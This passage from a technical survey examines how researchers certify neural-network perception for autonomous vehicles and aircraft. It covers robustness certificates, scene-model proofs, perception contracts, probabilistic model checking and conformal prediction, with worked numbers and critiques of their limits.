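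Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The theorem works because moving the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*, and the old and new clouds overlap. After the move, the winner's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ). The two limits are equal when *r* = R.

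With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. At that distance both shares could be 50%, and the vote might change. For a 224×224 colour image, this radius covers a uniform brightening of about 0.003 (1.16 ÷ 388), which is less than one grey level. It does not cover one black pixel turning white, which changes three colour values and so moves the image a distance of 1.73.

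Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a real network, so developers estimate it by sampling and use a lower confidence bound. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound on *p*A is only about 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. The guarantee is statistical, but unlike with a failure rate measured on the road, the sampled distribution is known, because the computer generates the noise.

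Larger radii need more noise, which hides detail in the picture. At σ = 0.5 the noise is half as large as the difference between black and white, so an ordinary network does badly. Developers either train the network on noisy images or, like Hedayatnia and colleagues, first use a second network to remove noise from each copy.

### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a given size of change. These are strong recent results:

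| Test images | Allowed change | Accuracy without any change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | L∞, 1 grey level | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | L2, 2.0 | 68% | 40% |

The L∞ results come from Ladner and colleagues, who describe networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. Even so, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 5% of the 60,000 cases. The ImageNet results come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be nine points too high or too low.

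For pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that another family of methods, based on the Lipschitz constant, gives the best results. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in the input. For the L2 distance, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. With scores of 5 and 3 and L = 1, the radius is 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41. The calculation needs one run of the network and no sampling.

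A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, which used to limit the networks' accuracy and size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type.

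### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby image. A network that overlooks a cyclist can have a valid certificate for "no cyclist". Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only because people have labelled the test images.

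Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, their guidance on assuring machine learning in vehicles, object that nobody can list all the images a car will meet. They find it unclear which safety claim such certificates could support. Even the next frame from the same camera is usually outside the neighbourhood. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the side against a pale wall, and 40 pixels along the edge of the coat change by half the brightness range in all three colour channels, the L2 distance is 0.5 × √120, or about 5.5, nearly five times the radius in the smoothing example. A developer who certifies a sample of images can estimate how often certificates hold on similar images, but this assurance is statistical and depends on how well the sample represents the images the car will meet.

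The changes that matter most on the road are larger still. Glare can wash out a whole region of the picture, a raindrop on the lens can blur hundreds of pixels, and a parked van may hide most of a child. An unfamiliar vehicle produces an entirely different image. Khlaaf and Ryan call the neighbourhoods now in use arbitrary and say that meaningful ones are hard to define. A limit of two grey levels is convenient for a tool but does not correspond to any road condition.

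Certificates are still useful against an attacker who can make small changes to the digital image, and against small errors in the camera's electronics, as long as the changes or errors stay within the certified radius. For driving safety, the strongest argument for this research may be that the same algorithms can prove other properties.

### Certificates for lighting and movement

Researchers have replaced "any small change to the pixels" with changes that have a physical meaning, of which brightness is the easiest to handle. A brightness change adds the same amount *c* to every pixel, so it depends on one number. A tool can put a layer in front of the network that turns *c* into an image, then prove the property for a range of *c*. In the toy network, *y* becomes 0.9 + 8*c*, which stays positive until the image darkens by more than 0.11. Tools can treat uneven lighting similarly, using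 a few numbers to describe how brightness varies across the image. In VNN-COMP 2026, two tools solved all 120 problems in a set that includes some adapted from an older test of this kind.

Camera movement is harder because pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle or distance. The MetaRoom problems in the same contest start from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. Each problem uses the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during a small camera movement, and the tool has to prove that the classification stays the same for every image within those limits. The limits cover the real movement but also allow many images that no camera position could produce, so a proof can fail even when the classification never changes during the real movement.

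The best tools proved 93 of the 100 MetaRoom properties and found counterexamples for six. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering a one-degree turn in steps of that size would take about 2,000 separate proofs for a single scene. Several tools also solved all 72 problems in a set based on slanted handwritten digits. A trained generator draws these digits, so the proofs cover only the slants it can produce. The same idea extends to proofs that cover all the images of a modelled scene and no longer depend on a particular photograph.

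### Object detectors and checks while driving

Most certificates apply to classifiers, but driving also requires locating objects. In the YOLO problems in the table, the property to prove is that at least one predicted box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 cases, on a reduced network with 52×52 images. The property covers missed objects but not false detections, because it allows extra boxes.

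A car could answer the objection about unseen images by calculating a certificate for each new image while driving and treating the result as doubtful when the radius is too small. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, argue that robots and autonomous vehicles need certificates at the point of use. Ordinary smoothing is far too slow for this. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, while a camera that takes 20 images a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each.

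Lin and colleagues run the network once and estimate the effect of the noise from a linear approximation. On small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4 and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, their method was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. But the radius depends on how accurate the approximation is, so an assessor would need a bound on its error before accepting the result as a proof. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem because their single-run certificate is mathematically exact.

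Even a fast filter would have two drawbacks. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet test, 79% of images were classified correctly, but only 64% were both classified correctly and certified at distance 1. A filter with that threshold would have rejected about one correct answer in five, and a car that slowed down each time would be hard to use. The filter would also accept stable errors. If a detector consistently fails to recognise an unusual vehicle, small pixel changes may hardly affect its answer, and every frame before a collision could pass the check.

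## Proving perception correct over a model of the scene and camera

A pixel-norm certificate covers only images that are almost identical to one photograph. To cover a whole landing approach, some researchers instead model how the camera forms its images. They describe every image that each true state can produce, then prove that the network's estimate is close enough to the truth for all of them. In the notation of the perception loop, the property is

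|network(camera(*s*, *e*)) − *s*| ≤ bound, for every *s* and *e* in stated ranges

Here "camera" means a formula, the scene model, and *e* stands for whatever else the formula includes, such as the light. If verification tools can handle the formula's operations, engineers can attach it to the front of the perception network and treat the two as one larger network that takes a handful of numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels. A tool can then split the range of positions into small cells and bound the output on each, using the same methods as for pixel changes. Some researchers also attach the controller and a model of the vehicle's motion, and prove where the vehicle can go, without bounding the error of the estimate.

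### Camera geometry

The simplest scene model is the pinhole camera, in which all light travels in straight lines through a single point. A point *X* metres to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* metres ahead appears in the image column

*u* = *f* · *X*/*Z* + *w*/2

where *w* is the width of the image and *f* the focal length, both in pixels. A similar formula gives the row. If *f* is 533, a sign 0.4 metres wide covers 213 pixels from 1 metre away and 107 pixels from 2 metres. At 1 metre, the sign's width in the image changes by one pixel for every 5 millimetres of distance, so two camera positions a few millimetres apart can produce the same image.

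The division by *Z* is a problem for tools that expect ReLU networks, which can only represent piecewise-linear functions. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) avoided the division for a landing aircraft by describing the aircraft by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image, which carries the same information as its position. Each pixel is white if a runway edge passes through it and black otherwise. They wrote this test as 68 ReLU neurons per pixel for each edge and calculated all the weights from the geometry, without training.

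Santa Cruz and Shoukry attached this camera model to a small controller network, with two layers of 128 neurons, that steers from 16×16 images. They divided the possible views into 4,096 cells and worked out how much the steering command could vary within each cell without the aircraft entering an unsafe region. A verification tool then checked that the command stayed within that limit, taking 76 seconds per cell on average. At that rate, checking all the cells would take about three and a half days. The proof assumes constant speed and looks 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight. They acknowledge that their model cannot include image noise and that the computation required grows with the number of pixels. A 640×480 image has 1,200 times as many pixels as theirs.

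Mitra and colleagues place *NNLander-VeriF* in the same group as AirVerif, another geometric tool. The group's case studies are an autonomous drone and vision-based landing. Its models are deterministic, so each position produces exactly one image. Some geometric methods therefore divide space into regions from which the camera sees the same image, and running the network once gives its output for the whole region. But a new region begins wherever any pixel changes, so the method suits only simple scenes and coarse images.

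An interval image, like those in the MetaRoom problems, gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of camera positions. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that computes such images for scenes built from triangles. The method works out which pixels each triangle might cover and at what depth, then merges the results. It allows the camera to shift but not to turn. Here too, the pixel ranges allow impossible images. If the edge of a white stripe can fall anywhere within a row of ten pixels, the interval image allows every pattern of black and white in that row, although the camera can only record a single edge.

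### Trained generators

Skid marks and worn paint are hard to describe geometrically. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) argue that complicated real scenes often have no exact formula that maps position to image. They used a generative proxy, a trained image generator that stands in for the camera in the proof.

The Stanford team's example is a taxiing aircraft. They took 10,000 images in a flight simulator, from the wing of a small aircraft on a 200-metre stretch of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they reduced the original 200×360 colour images to 8×16 grey pixels, so the perception network receives 128 numbers instead of 216,000.

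The team then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to tell them from the training images. They trained both until the generator's images were hard to distinguish. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verification tools can't handle this type of generator, so the team trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

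They attached the simpler generator to the perception network and divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the lowest and highest steering commands over all the images the generator could produce there. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft ends up near the centreline within 16 seconds.

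The proof covers exactly the images the generator can produce. At the ends of the latent range, the generator made images with visible flaws, so the team cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. To see what the generator missed, they computed how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. They did not expect exact matches, so strictly speaking the proof may cover none of the original images. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the method with proofs about noise, which would extend the guarantee to all images within a small distance of a generated one. This would not answer Santa Cruz and Shoukry's objection that researchers have only tested such generators on samples, with no guarantee that they model the camera correctly.

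In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the image generator's latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so an assessor can more easily see which conditions the proof covers. The proof allows the lighting to change at every step, which is more variation than occurs in reality. The generator has about 30,000 parameters and reproduces images from the driving simulator CARLA better than GANs with 14 to 130 times as many.

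The paper tests its verification procedure on emergency braking, using 10,000 cells that cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. With 32×32 grey images from an existing GAN, an earlier verification method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. It took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the failures have little to do with perception, because the model limits deceleration so much that even full braking from the first moment could not stop the car in time in about 32% of the starting states.

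With 32×32 colour images from the new generator, the procedure has so far decided 82% of the cells, but only for a perception network with 98,000 parameters. The benchmark's original network has 1.7 million parameters and uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. In about 10 hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and 10 with the original. But the original was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres against 38 for the smaller one. A developer who picks the easiest network to verify may therefore get a less accurate one.

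### Reconstructed 3D scenes

A Gaussian splat reconstructs a real place in three dimensions from photographs, representing it as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw an image, a program projects each blob onto the camera image, works out how strongly it covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. The images look realistic, and nobody has to model the scene by hand.

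Li and colleagues compute limits on the colour of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. They pass linear bounds through the drawing program, as verification tools do through a neural network. Two steps needed new methods: a matrix inversion, which ordinary bounds handle badly, and sorting the blobs by depth. Blobs may swap places as the camera moves, and a bound that allows every order can count the same blob in several places and greatly overestimate the pixel's brightness. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs, which gives the same colour for a fixed camera but tighter bounds for a moving one. In an example with three blobs, the upper limit for red fell from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

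The method can handle scenes with almost 880,000 blobs, but the bounds are loose. For an airport scene at 160×160 pixels, Li and colleagues let the camera rotate by up to 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) either way about one axis. The gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 0.40 on a scale where black to white is 1.73, or about 59 grey levels, but random sampling found an average variation of only about 3. Splitting the range of camera movement into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. A toy bulldozer scene took 45 minutes for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres at 80×80 pixels.

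These limits apply only to the images. In a second paper, *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass them through the networks that use the images, such as classifiers and pose estimators, to find the camera positions for which the network's answer is reliable. They also extend the method to neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network instead of in blobs.

### A bound on the estimated position from a sign

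Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, return to camera geometry and aim to bound the estimate itself. Their network estimates the camera's pose (its position and three rotation angles) relative to a flat object of known shape. They use a triangular slow-vehicle sign and a set of runway markings.

They first build an image generator without training it. They describe the object as polygons, two for the sign and 19 for the markings. The generator uses the pinhole equation to find where each corner appears in the image. To test whether a pixel lies inside a polygon, it computes one number per edge, which is positive if the pixel is on one side of the edge and negative if it is on the other. The pixel is inside if all the numbers have the same sign, which happens exactly when their absolute values add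 up to the absolute value of their sum. For a triangle, the numbers −2, −5 and −1 make both totals 8, so the pixel is inside. With −2, −5 and +1, the totals are 8 and 6, so it is outside. ReLU neurons can do this arithmetic, with fixed weights that come from the polygon corners, the pixel positions, and the camera's focal length and image size.

The generator then produces images from random poses to train the pose estimator, an ordinary network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. To bound the error, Santa Cruz and colleagues test the estimator on a regular grid of poses with spacing η (50 millimetres and 5 degrees) and record the largest error, ε. Their theorem extends this to the poses in between:

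error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the estimator. Any true pose is within η of a grid pose, so the images at the two poses differ by at most L₁η and the estimates by at most L₁L₂η. The estimate at the grid pose is wrong by at most ε, and the grid pose is up to η from the true one. Adding these bounds gives every term in the formula except δ, which allows for different poses that produce the same image. If up to *n* pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L₂√*n*.

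For the sign, the largest error over 1.58 million grid poses was 375 millimetres and L₂ was 0.165. The paper sets L₁ to 1 and δ to 0, so the bound is 50 × 1.165 + 375, or 434 millimetres. The bound for the angles is 21.8 degrees. For the markings, at distances of 1.2 to 4 metres, the bounds are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees.

The paper presents these as guaranteed limits, but the value of L₁ does not support that. Pixels in the generator's images are either 0 or 1, so a tiny movement can flip a pixel and change the image by a whole unit. If L₁ were 1 per millimetre, a half-millimetre movement could never flip a pixel, and the camera could cross the whole region in such steps without the image changing. The value of 0.165 for L₁L₂ is also implausible. It would mean the estimate could move by at most 165 millimetres when the camera moved a metre, which is incompatible with the paper's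 median error of only 57 millimetres. The paper gets δ by checking that no two grid poses give the same image, but a check on a 50-millimetre grid cannot detect poses a few millimetres apart that do.

Until someone supplies a valid constant, the 434-millimetre figure is the largest error in a very thorough test plus an unproved margin. A repair seems possible because the geometry limits how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses, but the resulting bound might be considerably looser.

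Classical methods can also estimate the pose, by finding the corners of the sign in the image and solving the pinhole equations. On 20,000 test images, the best of these methods had a median error of about 4 millimetres, but it gave no usable answer for 16% of the images, and its worst angular error was 66 degrees. The sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, which can cause errors in these methods. The network gave an answer for every test image, and its angular error was never more than 11.5 degrees.

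The one test with a real camera used the runway markings, scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres, with other objects in view. It used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The researchers combined the changes into frames, converted these to black and white, and removed small specks. They divided the range of poses into 27 cells and used a mask for each to hide everything outside the area where the markings could appear. A motion-capture system measured the true pose. The camera recorded 1,320 frames, and the paper gives errors for 12 representative ones, all within the bound. This is weak evidence because the camera's position varied by only 0.2 metres in height and distance, so almost any answer within that region would have satisfied a bound of 2 metres.

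Even with a valid L₁, the guarantee would depend on these conditions:

- The object is flat, its exact shape is known, and the camera is calibrated.
- The whole object is in view, from a pose inside the stated region.
- The region excludes poses from which the object looks the same, such as the sign turned by 120 degrees.
- The image is black and white, and the number of wrong pixels stays within the budget *n*. The wrong pixels may be clustered, but a large obstruction or a general change in the light would exceed the budget.
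- Other objects add no more wrong pixels than the budget allows after masking.

### What the three kinds of model can prove

| Scene model | What the proof covers | Size handled | What must be true of the real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera geometry | The vehicle's path or the error of the estimate, for every pose in a region | Two lines at 16×16 pixels in a closed loop; 19 polygons at 640×480 for a single estimate, with the gap described above | It sees the modelled shapes from the modelled angle, with few stray pixels |
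| Trained generator | The vehicle's path, for every image the generator can produce | 8×16 grey or 32×32 colour images; mostly perception networks of up to about 100,000 parameters | Its images lead to the same commands as images the generator can produce |
| Reconstructed scene | Limits on every pixel's colour, which can then go through a network | Almost 880,000 blobs; up to 200×200 pixels; mostly small camera movements | The place still looks as it did in the photographs, and the reconstruction is accurate |

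The last column lists the assumptions that no proof in the table can establish. They are easier to inspect for a geometric model than for a generator, because an engineer can measure a sign and calibrate a lens but can't tell from a generator's weights what it leaves out.

### Toy scenes and standardized objects

A runway made of two lines and a road with one stationary obstacle are far simpler than a city street, where pedestrians differ in shape, clothing and posture and are sometimes hidden behind vans. No engineer can write down the polygons of a pedestrian. A generator could produce pedestrians, but the largest closed-loop proofs so far use 32×32 images, in which a distant pedestrian might cover a single pixel. A faster computer would help with larger images but would not supply a complete description of the street.

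Supporters can reply that some perception tasks involve simpler scenes than a city street. The US Federal Aviation Administration publishes the exact dimensions of runway markings, and road signs come in standard shapes. For these objects the scene model already exists as a drawing, and an aircraft on final approach has a limited range of positions and angles. A proved bound on its estimated position would cover lighting and positions that no test flight included, as long as the model allowed for them.

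The reply is convincing for estimating position from a known marking, although an assessor would first need a valid bound much smaller than 2 metres. Even there, rubber deposits, snow or a shadow across the markings could use up the pixel budget. The proof would also cover only the markings, so an aircraft could estimate its position to within a few centimetres and still land on a runway where another aircraft is standing.

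## Proving the vehicle safe under a contract on perception error

A scene model has to describe every image the camera might record, so proofs that use one have mostly been limited to runways, signs and small pictures. A perception contract is a relation M(*s*, *ŝ*) that specifies which estimates *ŝ* the network may give for each true state *s*, without describing the images. Engineers then have to show that the vehicle stays safe with any estimates M allows (correctness) and that the real network never gives an estimate outside M (conformance).

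Quanta Magazine compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the needle at least 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds, and doesn't need to know why the speedometer is wrong.

### A lane-keeping example

Take a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane of 3.6 metres. Its centre can be up to 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane before the car touches a line. Let *s* be the offset to the right, in metres. Once a second the controller shifts the car back by a fifth of the estimated offset, while wind and the slope of the road push it by *w*, at most 4 centimetres either way:

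next *s* = *s* − 0.2*ŝ* + *w*

The simplest contract limits the error to *E* metres, so M is |*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ *E*. The worst case is a car at the right-hand limit whose network places it *E* too far to the left while the wind pushes it to the right. Its next offset is 0.9 − 0.2(0.9 − *E*) + 0.04, or 0.76 + 0.2*E*, which stays within 0.9 if *E* is at most 0.7. No other position in the lane gives a larger offset. A car that starts in the lane therefore never leaves it if no estimate is wrong by more than 0.7 metres, whatever pattern the errors follow.

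This contract is stricter than safety requires, because an error in the other direction only makes the car steer back harder. Solving the equation for *ŝ* gives the weakest contract that still works:

5(*s* − 0.86) ≤ *ŝ* ≤ 5(*s* + 0.86)

When the car is at the right-hand limit, the contract only requires the network to report an offset of at least 0.2 metres to the right. In the middle of the lane, the contract allows any estimate up to 4.3 metres either way. A single estimate outside the contract can put the car over the line if the wind is bad enough.

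In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu automatically computes weakest contracts for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's offset and heading from a camera. The method starts with a hypothetical network that can give any estimate and removes the estimates that lead off the taxiway. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and pointing outward by more than 11.66 degrees, the contract allows the network to wrongly place it near the centreline or wrongly report that it points roughly straight ahead, but not both.

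A real car also has a heading and a speed, so engineers use software for this step. Many tools rely on reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach and checks that no state in the set is unsafe. According to Mitra and colleagues, the main benefit of contracts is that once M replaces the camera and the network, engineers can use methods that control theorists have developed over decades for systems without learned components.

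### Checking the network against the contract

Mitra and colleagues acknowledge in the same survey that neural-network verifiers cannot prove conformance. A verifier proves a relation between a network's input and output, but the contract relates the output to the true offset, which the input image does not contain. A scene model could relate the image to the offset, but the proof would again depend on all the model's assumptions. Engineers therefore check conformance on data by comparing the estimates with true positions, which a simulator provides directly and a road test has to measure with extra instruments.

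Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, also fit the contract itself to data. For each true state, one regression predicts the typical estimate, and another predicts a radius around it that takes in a chosen share of the samples. The contract can then follow a network that is biased or that gets worse with distance. To find out how far the true share of conforming estimates could lie below the measured share, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples as

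*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*g*²)

Here *g* is the largest acceptable gap between the two shares, and *α* is the accepted probability that the gap is larger than *g*. Keeping the gap within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 samples.

The inequality assumes that the engineers chose the contract before they drew the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it then counts. An assessor should therefore ask for a fresh set. The share refers to single estimates. If 99% of estimates conform and the breaches are independent, a car that makes one estimate per second breaks its contract at least once in about 45% of one-minute drives. Most of those breaches may do no harm, but the proof does not cover them.

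An experiment in Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, suggests that safety depends heavily on whether perception errors stay within the contract. A car can't check this while driving, because it doesn't know the true state. But it can use the contract to work out which true states could have produced its current estimate, then act on the most dangerous one. If an estimate of 30 metres to the car ahead could come from any distance between 24 and 33, the controller brakes as if the distance were 24. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely, this correction kept 33 safe and made the trips only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suspect that the other 12 failed because the set of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true one.

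### Finding the light in which a landing is safe

A contract that covers all weather may allow such large errors that no proof succeeds. Under narrower conditions, the network's errors vary less and the contract is tighter. Mitra's group uses this relationship to compute part of an operational design domain instead of choosing it by hand.

Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Neural networks and conventional software estimate its position relative to the runway, and a controller guides it from 2,300 metres out down a 3-degree slope. Their procedure first fits a contract over a wide range of light levels and sun angles. It then uses reachability analysis to test whether every landing the contract allows stays within a narrowing corridor to the touchdown point. If some landings leave the corridor, the procedure shrinks the range of conditions, fits a new contract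 and repeats the test. It ends with either a set of conditions and a safety proof for them, or a specific condition in which the landing fails. A low sun was one of the conditions that could make the landing unsafe.

The guarantee that the search will end depends on the assumption that, as the range shrinks to a single condition, the contract shrinks to what the network actually does under that condition. Li and colleagues support this assumption with experiments, not a proof.

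The safe conditions can also form an irregular set, in which a given light level is acceptable at one sun angle but not at another. The ODD tables that Werner and colleagues adapted from the car standard cannot make one row depend on another, so they could record such a set only by leaving out some safe combinations. An operator can calculate the sun's angle from the time and the runway's position. Light level is harder to determine, because in this study it is a simulator setting that someone has to match to a real light meter's reading. Rain or a dirty lens stays outside the computed ODD unless an engineer adds it to the list of conditions to vary.

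### From a confusion matrix to a probability

The contracts so far either hold or fail. Another group of methods accepts that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculates how often its errors take the vehicle into an unsafe state. These methods start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. They divided the heading into three classes:

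| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network reports "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. A similar matrix covers the offset, which is divided into five classes. Combining these matrices with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or STORM calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state, defined here as being more than 8 metres from the centreline or having a heading error above 35 degrees.

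The published tables let a reader calculate two steps by hand. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, it correctly continues straight with probability 0.61. It mistakenly turns right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network reports a leftward heading, and left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding 35 degrees, so the chance of a bad state within two steps is about 1%. PRISM can do the same calculation for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, and the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation.

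The model is coarse, since every turn moves the aircraft by a whole class, and the probabilities are only estimates. The team used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the result, but FACT could not get beyond four steps within two hours. Reaching four steps required removing the transitions that never occurred in the data. The network never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a leftward heading, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. In a three-step test that FACT could finish with and without such transitions, removing them made very little difference.

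The analysis also assumes that the images represent the conditions of use, with no distribution shift. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters by splitting the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps:

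| Light | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark mixed at random, as in the full data set | 30.7% |

In each case the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the calculation assumes the worst possible start for the remaining probability. Part of the 3.0% may therefore come from bad starting positions. The 30.7% doesn't apply to either a bright day or a dark one, and it would be different if Boeing had collected more bright images. An assessor who receives a single probability should ask for a separate one for each lighting condition.

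Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. If the error probability is at most *ε* in every stretch of the journey, whatever the light, then the error probability over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. The rule holds only if each stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition from which the same *ε* applies again. With *ε* at 3%, the bound over ten stretches is already 26%.

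Tying the confusion matrix to the vehicle's requirement can also change which detector is judged best. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that draws on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, models a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. Tuning the detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible did not always give the highest probability of meeting this requirement, because such tuning usually produces more false detections, which can make the car stop unnecessarily. The chapter therefore proposes confusion matrices whose classes reflect what the controller does. Confusing an obstacle on the pavement with an empty pavement, for example, makes no difference if the car drives on in both cases.

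### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. In the lane-keeping example, suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 999 drives, and the 950th smallest of these errors is 0.62 metres. On the next drive, the largest error is at most 0.62 metres with a probability of at least 95%. Since the proof tolerates errors of up to 0.7 metres, the car also stays in its lane with a probability of at least 95%.

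The argument assumes the drives are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order, including the new one, would not change any probabilities. The new drive's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being in the first 950. In general, with *n* calibration drives and an accepted failure probability *δ*, the bound is the error at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

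If that position is greater than *n*, there is no such error in the list and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires *n* ≥ 1/*δ* − 1, which is 19 drives for 95%. The running example's target of one dangerous miss per 100 million segments sets *δ* to 10⁻⁸, which requires at least 99,999,999 calibration segments with known true positions. With exactly that many, the bound is the largest error among them, so a single error above 0.7 metres would make the lane-keeping proof fail.

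Even this number is optimistic, because the probability of 1 − *δ* is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. An unlucky set gives a bound that fails more often. To be 95% confident that the bound from their own set fails with probability at most *δ*, the engineers need about 300 million segments, as many as direct testing would need if it found no failures.

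Exchangeability also fails easily. Consecutive images from one drive resemble each other, so the example treats a whole drive as one sample. The alternative is to bound the error at each step separately and add up the risks. For a 90-step drive with a total risk of 5%, each step can have a risk of only 0.056%. This requires at least 1,799 drives, and the resulting bounds are loose.

### Bounds that depend on the state

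*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bounds by accounting for perception being worse in some places than in others. The method splits the possible states into regions and divides the 5% risk among them. In each region, it applies the conformal rule to the largest error from each run. It then computes every state the vehicle can reach under those bounds. An optimisation program chooses the region boundaries and the risk shares.

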